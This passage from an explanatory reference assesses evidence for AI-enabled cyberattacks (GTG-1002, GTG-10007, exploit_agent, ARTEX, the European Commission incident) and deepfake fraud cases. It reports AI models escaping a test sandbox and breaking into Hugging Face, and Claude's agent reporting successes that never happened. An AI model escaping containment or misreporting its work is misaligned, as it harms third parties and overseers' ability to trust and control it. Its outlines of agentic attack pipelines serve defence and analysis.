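The attribution to Russia is stronger than the attribution to a particular Russian agency. Anthropic's evidence is a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets and the methods. It says its view is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft makes the same link based on technical similarities with earlier operations. But CPO Magazine reports that ReliaQuest had described a similar campaign linked to a different group, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft says the two groups use similar tactics but operate separately. Because Anthropic relies partly on public reporting, its agreement with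 Microsoft should not count as fully independent confirmation.

Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 only indirectly. It shows that Anthropic's investigators recognised a real espionage campaign from their logs in 2026, which is some reason to trust the same team's work from 2025. It has no bearing on whether Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, or on who was behind that campaign.

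### GTG-10007: a search for flaws that ran around the clock

The September 2026 report also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. They targeted about fifty organisations in fields such as education, retail, energy, healthcare and government. The group stood out for its research programme, which looked for unknown flaws in other companies' software. Much of this work continued while the operators were away.

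Agents examined the software of network equipment and of a major security product, proposed possible flaws and tested them on copies in the group's laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month, but models often report flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. The operators did confirm several previously unknown flaws in the security product in their laboratory, and the wider effort produced working attack code for several families of equipment. Anthropic does not name the products, so outsiders can't check the count.

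Thirteen other agents collected material from websites on a schedule, including public pages of the American military. Most of the unattended activity was therefore preparation, since testing software in one's own laboratory and reading public websites are not intrusions. People took a larger part once the group was inside a network, where agents searched for credentials and data and moved from machine to machine, usually with an operator involved.

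In the three successful thefts or break-ins that Anthropic reports, the group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The last incident seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the operators did their hands-on work "exclusively" against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the agents may have obtained the records with little human help, or "hands-on" may have a narrower meaning than it seems to.

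Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. CyberScoop reported that the two undergraduates ran the whole research programme, which is more than Anthropic claims. Anthropic calls the operation espionage because the collected material matched the interests of Chinese state intelligence, but it does not say that the state directed or paid for it. Students hoping to sell their work or impress an employer might have collected much the same material. Without published indicators or an overlapping report from another company, the account of GTG-10007 is as hard to check as that of GTG-1002.

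Anthropic places several other cases from 2026 at the most autonomous end of its range. They include the extortionist GTG-50020 and two operations that used stolen AI keys, one by affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group (GTG-50014) and one by a lone hacktivist (GTG-50029). Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. More autonomy let attackers work faster and on more victims at once, but did not necessarily make any single theft worse.

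### OpenAI's and Microsoft's accounts

OpenAI's published cases describe attackers using its models for assistance. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), released a month before the GTG-1002 report, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". One case in the report, which OpenAI (2025) also published separately, concerned users interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry who used ChatGPT for help with deceptive e-mails and scripts. The attribution is better supported than the one for GTG-1002, because the activity overlapped with that of groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one instance, the e-mail address used for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

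The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, influence operations and one set of accounts, probably in China, that looked for information about Americans. None involves a network break-in. The set of accounts comes closest, since its users asked for guidance on face-swapping software and drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts that resembled attempts to manipulate them. This was preparation, and a person asked for each part of it. A romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men used an automated chatbot, but human operators took over much of the conversation.

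A further case in the February report shows how little of an operation one developer may see. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned more only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI inferred from these reports that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The reports also mentioned other AI models running on the operators' own computers.

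OpenAI's later publications add little. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, is about propaganda. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's own models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That case is different because the models had escaped from a test and no outside attacker was using them.

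The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that attackers orchestrate intrusions with Claude and use ChatGPT for office work. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI helped with Microsoft's investigation of the hotel campaign, so it has probably seen more intrusion activity than appears in its case studies. Attackers also switch between models. The OpenAI reports do show that many malicious users, some of them state-backed, were still using AI as an assistant in 2026.

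Microsoft likewise reported in *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) that most malicious use of AI centred on producing text, code or media, for example to write phishing messages, translate, summarise stolen data or correct malware. VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* summarises Microsoft's view that people still made the key decisions and that criminal use of agents was not yet widespread.

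By the autumn, Microsoft's emphasis had shifted a little. Its annual *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, said that agentic systems were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle" (Microsoft, 2026). *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) lists automated ransomware attacks among the report's examples of change. Microsoft was describing early orchestration, but in much milder terms than Anthropic had used.

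The two companies' accounts differ mostly because Anthropic picked its most notable cases, a majority of which involved AI carrying out or orchestrating the attack, while Microsoft described what attackers usually do. Most attackers can be using AI only for assistance while a growing minority go much further. Microsoft may also miss some of that minority. It screens 5.2 billion e-mails a day, which helps it notice AI-written phishing, but without the attacker's exchanges with a model, it has more difficulty telling whether a person or an agent chose the next command inside a victim's network.

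## Intrusions reported by investigators, victims and governments

Investigators without access to a model's logs work from the victim's records, files the attacker left behind and sometimes a server the attacker failed to secure. In 2026 they could often establish from this evidence that AI agents had taken part in an attack, but seldom how much of the work people had done.

### How investigators recognise an agent

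After the model's own logs, the best evidence that an attack used AI is a copy of the agent's written instructions, which attackers sometimes leave on a victim's machine or inside their malware. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined in May 2026, contains a fixed prompt, which confirms that it uses AI. The program sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, then taps or swipes according to the model's answer.

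However, instructions show only what the attacker wanted an agent to do, and the agent may have done much less. The attacker may not even have written the instructions. Free attack software usually includes its author's instructions, so investigators who recover them may learn more about the author than about the person who downloaded the software.

Code style is weaker evidence, though it can be telling. In CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, Google found comments identifying blocks of code that did nothing. Google thinks the attacker probably asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious code, and the model labelled the filler. A human programmer would be unlikely to label code meant to disguise an attack. But such comments can't be used to identify who ran the attack, and an attacker can remove much of the evidence by deleting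 them.

Speed is evidence of automation but not of AI, since ordinary scripts are fast too, and an agent instructed to work slowly could pass for a person. The attacker's response to failure is more informative. When a command fails, a simple script stops or repeats itself, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. This can also mislead, because a careful programmer can write alternatives into a script in advance.

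Staging servers, where attackers keep their tools and stolen data, can hold all of this evidence together, along with lists of targets. Attackers sometimes leave these servers open to the internet by mistake. Exposed servers are the richest source outsiders have, but the listed targets were not necessarily breached, and several people may have used the same server. Agents' own reports may also describe successes that never happened, as Claude's did during GTG-1002. Attackers who leave servers exposed are careless and may not be typical.

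### A zero-day found before its use

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a script that exploited a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Prominent cybercriminals were working together and planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks its early discovery may have prevented the attack, so the case is evidence of how criminals prepare rather than of a successful break-in.

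The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Because the program was running as written, the flaw didn't cause a crash.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but the style of the script is evidence only that a model helped write it. Google bases its claim about the discovery on the type of flaw. It argues that automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, while language models are good at noticing where code contradicts its author's intention. That is plausible, but people who read code carefully also find such errors, so a criminal could have found this one without a model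 and then used one to write the script.

Even if Google is right on both points, the AI only assisted the people who planned the operation. Nothing in the script suggests that an agent would have run it.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September, Google reported that an attacker, probably after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a team of AI agents there (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). The agents scanned other systems and stole thousands of credentials, fixing their own errors and changing network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses.

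Google's Mandiant unit, which responds to incidents for clients, investigated the case. Its evidence included the attacker's files with instructions for the agents on how to scan and what to collect. These files and the stolen credentials are better evidence than the style of a script, because the files show the intended division of work and the credentials show that the operation achieved something. Techzine reports that the credentials belonged to third parties. The number of stolen credentials is not a count of victims, because one careless organisation can leak dozens of keys and some of them may no longer work.

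The six-hour figure is a little ambiguous. CyberInsider applies it to building and launching the operation, and SiliconANGLE applies it to the theft of the credentials. Both accounts put the first break-in before the attacker assembled the agents, so the six hours probably began when the attacker was already inside and don't cover the whole intrusion. Six hours is still very fast for an operation of this size.

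Google did not call this attack fully autonomous, and said in the same report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. A group with suspected links to China had tried to design one with Gemini, but was still trying to build it when Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Cybersecurity Dive describes another effort, in which a China-linked espionage group built an automated pipeline for breaking in and for the work that follows, and could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.

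John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, went further in the ITPro article that quotes him in its title, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is a sensible assumption for planning a defence, but it is not a measurement. If it is even roughly true, traces of AI in an attack will soon be about as informative as evidence that the attacker used a search engine, and the important question will be how much the AI did.

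### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on exploit_agent, the system used in what the group's analysts believe was the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google found the system and data stolen from victims on an exposed server.

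exploit_agent uses security updates to find flaws it can attack. When a software maker fixes a flaw, comparing the new code with the old shows where the flaw was. The system continuously compares versions of popular web applications, works out the flaw behind each fix, writes an attack and launches it against computers whose owners have not yet installed the update. Skilled attackers have long studied updates this way, but they had to do much of the work themselves and choose when to attack. According to Otto, the system uses several agents and combines leading models with others that run locally, where no model developer can see how they are used.

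Records on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells, which suggests the operators expected to find other criminals already inside. That expectation fits a system aimed at well-known flaws.

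Google did not name a group or a state. Its evidence that the hackers spoke Russian is the comments in the code, which Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) says were in an installation on one server. The comments suggest that a Russian speaker developed the system, operated it, or both. If one person wrote it and another used it, the comments reveal only the writer's language.

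The link between the software and the stolen data is the hardest part to judge. The software shows that the system could go from a published fix to a break-in by itself, and the data shows that somebody broke in, but neither alone shows that the system was working by itself when the data was stolen. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that it was the first case Google had identified in which models automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to enter organisations. She was describing real intrusions, so Google may well have records that connect the two, but it did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the finding more cautiously, as a system "set up" to get as far as an attempted break-in without a person directing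 each step.

### The two "firsts" compared

A year earlier, Anthropic had called GTG-1002 the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The two claims don't conflict, because humans supervised GTG-1002, while the attack with exploit_agent ran unsupervised at least from the search for a flaw to entry.

What happened after entry is less clear. Vanderlee's description ends at that point, and the words Otto quotes from Google also cover only discovery and exploitation. Otto's own summary is broader and says that no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. The scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords may have run automatically too, or a person may have started them after seeing which break-ins had worked. So the November attack was more autonomous than GTG-1002 at the point of entry, but there is better evidence that AI was used in the later stages of GTG-1002.

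Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google's analysts placed the threat at "Stage 5" on the company's own scale, at which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This seems to contradict the claim that no person took part. The most likely explanation is that Google counts whoever sets up and owns the system as an operator, even if that person does nothing during the attack.

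The change since September was also more gradual than the dates of the two statements suggest. The September report, in which Google said it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline in use, covered activity it tracked between April and June. Up to five months of activity therefore separate that statement from the November one, although they were made two months apart.

### Free frameworks in the autumn of 2026

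Attackers can use free alternatives instead of building a system like exploit_agent. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source agentic offensive framework that appeared in July 2026 and uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the FBI warned in November that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access, such as an administrator's powers, less than three hours after first targeting a system. These were presumably the faster intrusions, so that speed may not be typical.

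By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant had published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which offers guidance on defending against such frameworks. Google also linked two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, to activity against an American aerospace organisation and to scans of organisations across Asia. Earlier, in August, attackers compromised customers' installations of PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. According to Information Age, the attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets for a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

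The autumn attacks had precursors. In May Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that had used two free frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Another framework, CyberStrikeAI, was used in both the autumn attacks and an earlier campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so an attacker who takes one over is well placed to go further into the network. The use of CyberStrikeAI does not show whether agents ran the FortiGate campaign or only helped with parts of it.

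#### Three servers aimed at Japan

The most detailed evidence from the autumn comes from TrendAI, the enterprise division of the security company Trend Micro. Its researchers analysed three exposed server environments that attackers had used mainly against Japanese organisations. They found target lists, logs, command histories and results, so they could compare how much of the work AI had done in each case.

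On the first server, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents. The framework covered every stage from reconnaissance to extracting data and writing reports, and could produce fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, the agents carried out what TrendAI calls "validation activity" on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation had a report in the same format with an index of evidence, which convinced the researchers that the platform, not a person taking notes, had produced the reports. Validation means checking whether a weakness is real, so the agents did not necessarily break into every organisation.

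The second operation lasted 24 days in August and September. A person led it, using a language model to plan and build tools faster. One aim was to get cheap AI computing power. The attacker broke into a server for maps and geographic data that still had its default credentials, and stole land and commercial records, Windows credentials and e-mail data.

The third attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI estimates that this experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 against systems exposed to the internet, including network equipment from several manufacturers. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator, and it does not know which AI models the attackers used.

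As in Anthropic's cases, the most automated operation was not obviously the most damaging. The theft described in most detail came from the operation that a person led, while the 44 agents left mainly neat reports on possible ways in. Three servers are far too few to judge whether agents are bad at stealing, and the automated campaign was very short.

#### The European Commission

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported.

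The incident reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. At least part of the disruption was precautionary. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission had taken several applications down itself and had since restored most of them (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Martin reports that investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. However, the Commission notified "affected individuals", so a smaller breach is possible. The investigation was still open, and the Commission had not identified the attackers.

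Regnier confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, but he did not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, had identified it as ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The identification is credible because CERT-EU is well placed to recognise the traces of a public framework, but it has reached the public only second-hand. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how much of the attack humans carried out themselves, because someone can leave ARTEX running overnight or use it for one scan and do the rest by hand. Regnier's phrase "AI-generated cyber campaign" could also describe almost any level of human involvement.

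#### Switzerland, Italy and Britain

Between 23 and 26 November, three more governments reported attacks by AI agents. Switzerland reported five attacks, four of them successful. Two of the successful attacks were against operators of critical infrastructure, but The Hacker News reports no major disruption. The targeted operators belong to at least two sectors. Switzerland's definition of critical infrastructure includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Because the agency did not name the victims, outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers got near a power station or only into a telephone company's office computers.

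The Swiss agency mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of available frameworks, not as the tools used in the five attacks. It also found that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October. This indicates growing supply, but security testers or curious people may be using many of those tools.

Italy's incident response team, CSIRT Italia, described campaigns in which agents compromised a "large number" of systems within a few hours. That quantity is vague, but the team had observed some of the cases itself, which makes its account more valuable than a warning compiled from other people's reports. The agents adapted within seconds, worked in parallel and combined software flaws, configuration mistakes and stolen credentials. Their ability to adapt is better evidence that an agent was involved than speed alone.

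In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some caused downtime on internet-facing services, and others gave attackers a foothold for more work by agents. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, including passwords and keys left in shared code, badly configured systems, and services with default logins or none at all. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's view that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

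This is good news for any organisation that does the basics, but the attacks can still do harm. A forgotten key might once have gone unnoticed for years because no attacker had the patience to look for it. According to the NCSC, an agent can search exhaustively and find the key in minutes, and running one costs little, especially with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. TrendAI reached the same conclusion about its Japanese cases, and Hultquist about exploit_agent. The zero-day from May is the main exception among the cases here, because criminals had found a flaw that installing updates promptly would not have fixed.

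Britain's NCSC considers current agent frameworks noisy and therefore easy to notice, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. CSIRT Italia says each action an agent takes looks like normal traffic. These accounts can both be right, because a single request to a login page is unremarkable, but someone looking at the whole pattern could notice ten thousand requests in an unusual order from an unfamiliar address.

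The attacks probably did increase, though none of the three agencies' accounts gives a rate that would show by how much. Organisations in Switzerland reported all five cases within a few days, just after warnings from the FBI and Google and the news from Brussels, so some of them may simply have realised what to look for or learned that the authorities wanted to know. But that publicity came in November and cannot by itself explain a rise that the NCSC dates from September. The release of ARTEX in July is a plausible cause.

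### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in one of the year's best-known AI intrusions. Otto reports that the activity did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI. According to Mancini, he accused the company of disregarding public safety, lacking transparency and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI rejected the criticism and pointed to the technical report it had published on the incident.

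This reference counts the case separately because nobody ordered the break-in. Counts of AI-enabled attacks are meant to show how criminals and governments use AI, and an accident during a developer's test is not evidence of that. The remedies also differ, since better containment of the test might have protected Hugging Face, but arresting hackers or banning their accounts would not have. The distinction matters less to the victim, whose systems need much the same protection either way. The incident also has some bearing on Google's November claim. It shows that AI agents can break into a real company without a person directing them, which makes an unattended criminal attack more plausible, but it does not show that the hackers behind exploit_agent carried one out.

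## Deepfake fraud cases from police, courts and companies

Deepfake frauds usually leave good evidence of the money lost, but the evidence that AI was involved varies widely between cases.

The large frauds against companies mostly follow the same pattern. Someone who can move the firm's money hears from a person posing as a senior executive about a confidential deal, sees or hears a deepfake of that executive on a call, and pays.

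### The Arup transfer

A widely cited case began in mid-January 2024, when a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction. The message appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Within a week he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports.

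The victim discovered the fraud only after the last transfer, and the police received a report on 29 January. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), senior police officer Baron Chan said everyone on the video call except the victim was an imitation.

In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature in June 2024, the Secretary for Security said the fraudsters had recorded the deepfake video conference in advance and the employee had no interaction with them during it. The police believed the fraudsters had made the recording from public videos of the finance chief. The fake finance chief gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters then sent further payment instructions by instant message.

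So nobody had to maintain a deepfake while answering questions. A meeting in which the boss does all the talking and then rushes off is also unlikely to alarm many employees.

The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that, besides the recording, the fraudsters used WhatsApp, e-mail and one-to-one video conferences with the Hong Kong staff, and told other employees to attend the meeting too. The government's statement about interaction covers only the group conference, so some of the one-to-one calls may have been live.

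Arup named itself as the victim in May 2024. Its spokesperson told CNN that "fake voices and images were used" and that the fraud had not compromised the firm's internal systems (*British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*). The police and the company agree that the fraudsters used deepfakes, which is better confirmation than most cases have. But both may be relying on the same employee's description, and the government did not mention a recovered recording in its answer.

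### The same plot in Hong Kong and Singapore

In the same month, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone who also posed as a British finance chief. After a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, the fraudsters got almost HK$4 million (about US$500,000). The police again believed that the fraudsters had altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The employee would probably have asked questions in a meeting that long, so someone may also have been talking live, though the official account doesn't mention it.

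The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a similar case. On 24 March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality, and the fraudsters had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 25 March, he joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive and others. The next day, he transferred more than US$499,000 to a local company account that the fraudsters controlled, and they moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong.

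The fraudsters then asked for another US$1.4 million. The director realised that something was wrong and on 27 March alerted his bank, which told the police. A day later the Hong Kong police froze the money that had reached the city, and the Singapore police seized the roughly US$5,000 left in the first account. The authorities secured the whole sum mainly because the director raised the alarm within about a day of paying. Without the second request, the fraudsters might have had time to move the money on.

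The case also casts doubt on how well public warnings work. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025) came out on 12 March, twelve days before the first message.

### The largest alleged losses

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men over a series of frauds that allegedly took more than US$129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) gives exact losses for six victims, which add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The six include two American hospital systems, a bank, a pet food company and a British financial technology company, which lost the most at $11.6 million.

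According to the indictment, the group chose employees with authority to make large transfers. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the first message sometimes came through an electronic signature service. A phone or video call followed, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that one defendant usually played the lawyers and had a script for the part. The money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, and then into cryptocurrency.

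The lawyer may matter more than the deepfake. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, points out that the lawyer supplied a reason for not consulting anybody. To an employee who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, the ordinary precaution of mentioning a large payment to a colleague looks like a breach of contract. Impersonating the lawyer also takes less AI, because an employee who has never spoken to him can't tell whether the voice is right.

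These are allegations, and the three men are presumed innocent. Police in Spain and Britain arrested them between June and September 2026, and the extradition requests are pending. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department called the technology "super intelligence" in its press release and named no tools, so the release doesn't show what software the men allegedly used. Convictions might not establish that either, since prosecutors don't have to prove how the voices were made.

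One reported loss in Italy is more than four times as large as Arup's but less well confirmed. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the chairman of Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, received a WhatsApp message in February 2026 that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller with the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million (US$108 million) abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

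Fideuram soon noticed irregularities, and authorities in three countries recovered about €53 million. Reuters' sources say that €36 million is still missing, although their other figures would leave €42 million. The whole account, including the cloned voice, comes from two unnamed people, and both banks declined to comment. If the sources are right, the fraudsters used AI only to impersonate the lawyer, and they impersonated the chief executive only in writing.

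### Private victims

In 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million to an account abroad. Reuters reports that the money was later recovered.

Parents and grandparents are more common targets. In what the FBI calls a distress scam, the caller imitates a relative who is in trouble and needs money at once. Americans reported losing more than $5 million to these calls in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), and the callers have begun to imitate a wider range of relatives and friends.

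Alleged voice-cloning calls to families are among the hardest cases to verify because the calls are short, the victims are frightened and hardly anyone records them. A sobbing stranger on a bad line can fool some parents without any software, so a victim's sincere belief that the voice sounded exactly like their relative's is weak evidence of cloning.

*Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a romance and investment scam ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Victims first received a text from a woman who claimed to have saved the wrong number. They later saw her on video calls, with an AI-generated face, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million, well above the Arup loss.

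Impersonating a stranger has an advantage over impersonating a boss, because the victim has no memory of the real person to compare with the face on the screen and no other number for that person.

AI can also help with fraud in less visible ways. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. It also describes a French-speaking criminal linked to ShinyHunters who used a stolen AI key to continue developing an online shop for stolen payment-card records, at a web address that imitated the French national police. AI helped build the shop's software, and no deepfake was needed. The report also describes voice cloning for propaganda, in which an Iranian operator used Claude in a system that imitated three Iranian writers.

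### Identity checks and job interviews

Online lenders can verify applicants by comparing their face on camera with an identity document. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a group in Hong Kong allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to get past such checks and apply to finance companies for loans. Police arrested nine people in August 2023. The Hong Kong government calls this the first detected case of AI face-swapping and says it involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup loss.

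The police found this group through their own intelligence work. That may be typical of the crime, since a lender fooled by a deepfake sees a borrower who didn't repay and has no obvious reason to report a deepfake.

According to SecureWorld, the FBI documented widespread use of altered voices and video in online job interviews in 2025, with reported losses of about $13 million. That sum probably understates the harm, because the applicant often wants access more than money, and a new employee is given a password and perhaps a company laptop.

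SecureWorld connects these interviews with North Korea, which places remote IT workers in American companies to earn money for its weapons programmes and steal data. But the FBI's report covers the North Korean schemes separately, and those schemes don't depend on deepfaked video. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered stock photograph. He passed four video interviews, apparently with his own face. The company caught him when his work computer began loading malware.

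### Which fakes anyone has examined

The best public evidence of a deepfake comes from a fraud in Singapore in May 2026. Someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet sent the victim a WhatsApp message inviting them to meet Prime Minister Lawrence Wong on Zoom. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a call in which fake versions of officials, including Singapore's president and Canada's foreign minister, discussed the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. The fake prime minister then gave closing remarks in which he acknowledged the victim's attendance.

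Afterwards, a supposed lawyer persuaded the victim to transfer at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), the sum given in the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. A letter with what looked like Wong's signature promised that the government would return the money within 15 business days. According to MustShareNews' *Deepfakes of PM Wong & other senior govt officials*, the victim eventually became suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

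In this case the police obtained the footage. The speakers' lips didn't match the words, and all the speech came through a single account. The background was distorted and partly hid the Zoom logo. The police concluded from this evidence that the fraudsters had added false speech to prepared videos and manipulated the images with AI.

The first two flaws are good evidence of dubbing, which doesn't require AI. The police base their conclusion that AI altered the video on the third. A list of visible flaws is weaker evidence than a laboratory analysis, but investigators have looked at this fake, and their finding doesn't depend on the victim's memory. The footage also shows how a recording can pass for a live meeting, because the fraudsters only had to prepare a line that mentioned the guest.

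The other cases have less behind them:

| Case | Who says that AI was used | Public evidence about the fake itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong loan applications, 2022–23 | Police, after nine arrests | Police refer to a face-swapping program |
| Arup, January 2024 | Police and the company | Police describe a recording but do not mention having it |
| Hong Kong trading company, May 2024 | Police, as a belief | As for Arup |
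| Singapore finance director, March 2025 | Police | The police statement mentions no footage |
| American indictment, 2024–26 | Prosecutors | The press release names no tools, and no court has tested the evidence |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | Two unnamed sources | None |
| False prime minister, Singapore, May 2026 | Police | Police have the footage and list its flaws |

A missing recording doesn't make a deepfake unlikely. Fraudsters have no reason to leave a copy, and few people record a call they believe is confidential.

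### Attempts that failed

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential deal. Bloomberg reported that the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Cloning a person's voice doesn't give an impostor that person's memories. A recording like the one in the Arup case couldn't have answered the question either, but the lack of an answer would have been suspicious.

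Two months earlier, the Guardian had reported a failed attempt to defraud the advertising group WPP. Fraudsters set up a video meeting and used a cloned voice and public footage to impersonate senior people, including the chief executive, Mark Read. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, an explanation too vague to show how they detected the fraud.

In an attempted fraud described in the American indictment, an employee of a New York investment firm received a message in October 2024 from someone posing as the chief executive. It concerned a confidential deal and told the employee to contact a lawyer. Edelson reports that the employee believed the message and authorised a payment of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped the transfer at the last moment. The fraud failed because the employee could not complete the payment alone.

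Calling back through a known channel can also work if it happens before any money is sent. The victim of the fake prime minister contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet only after paying.

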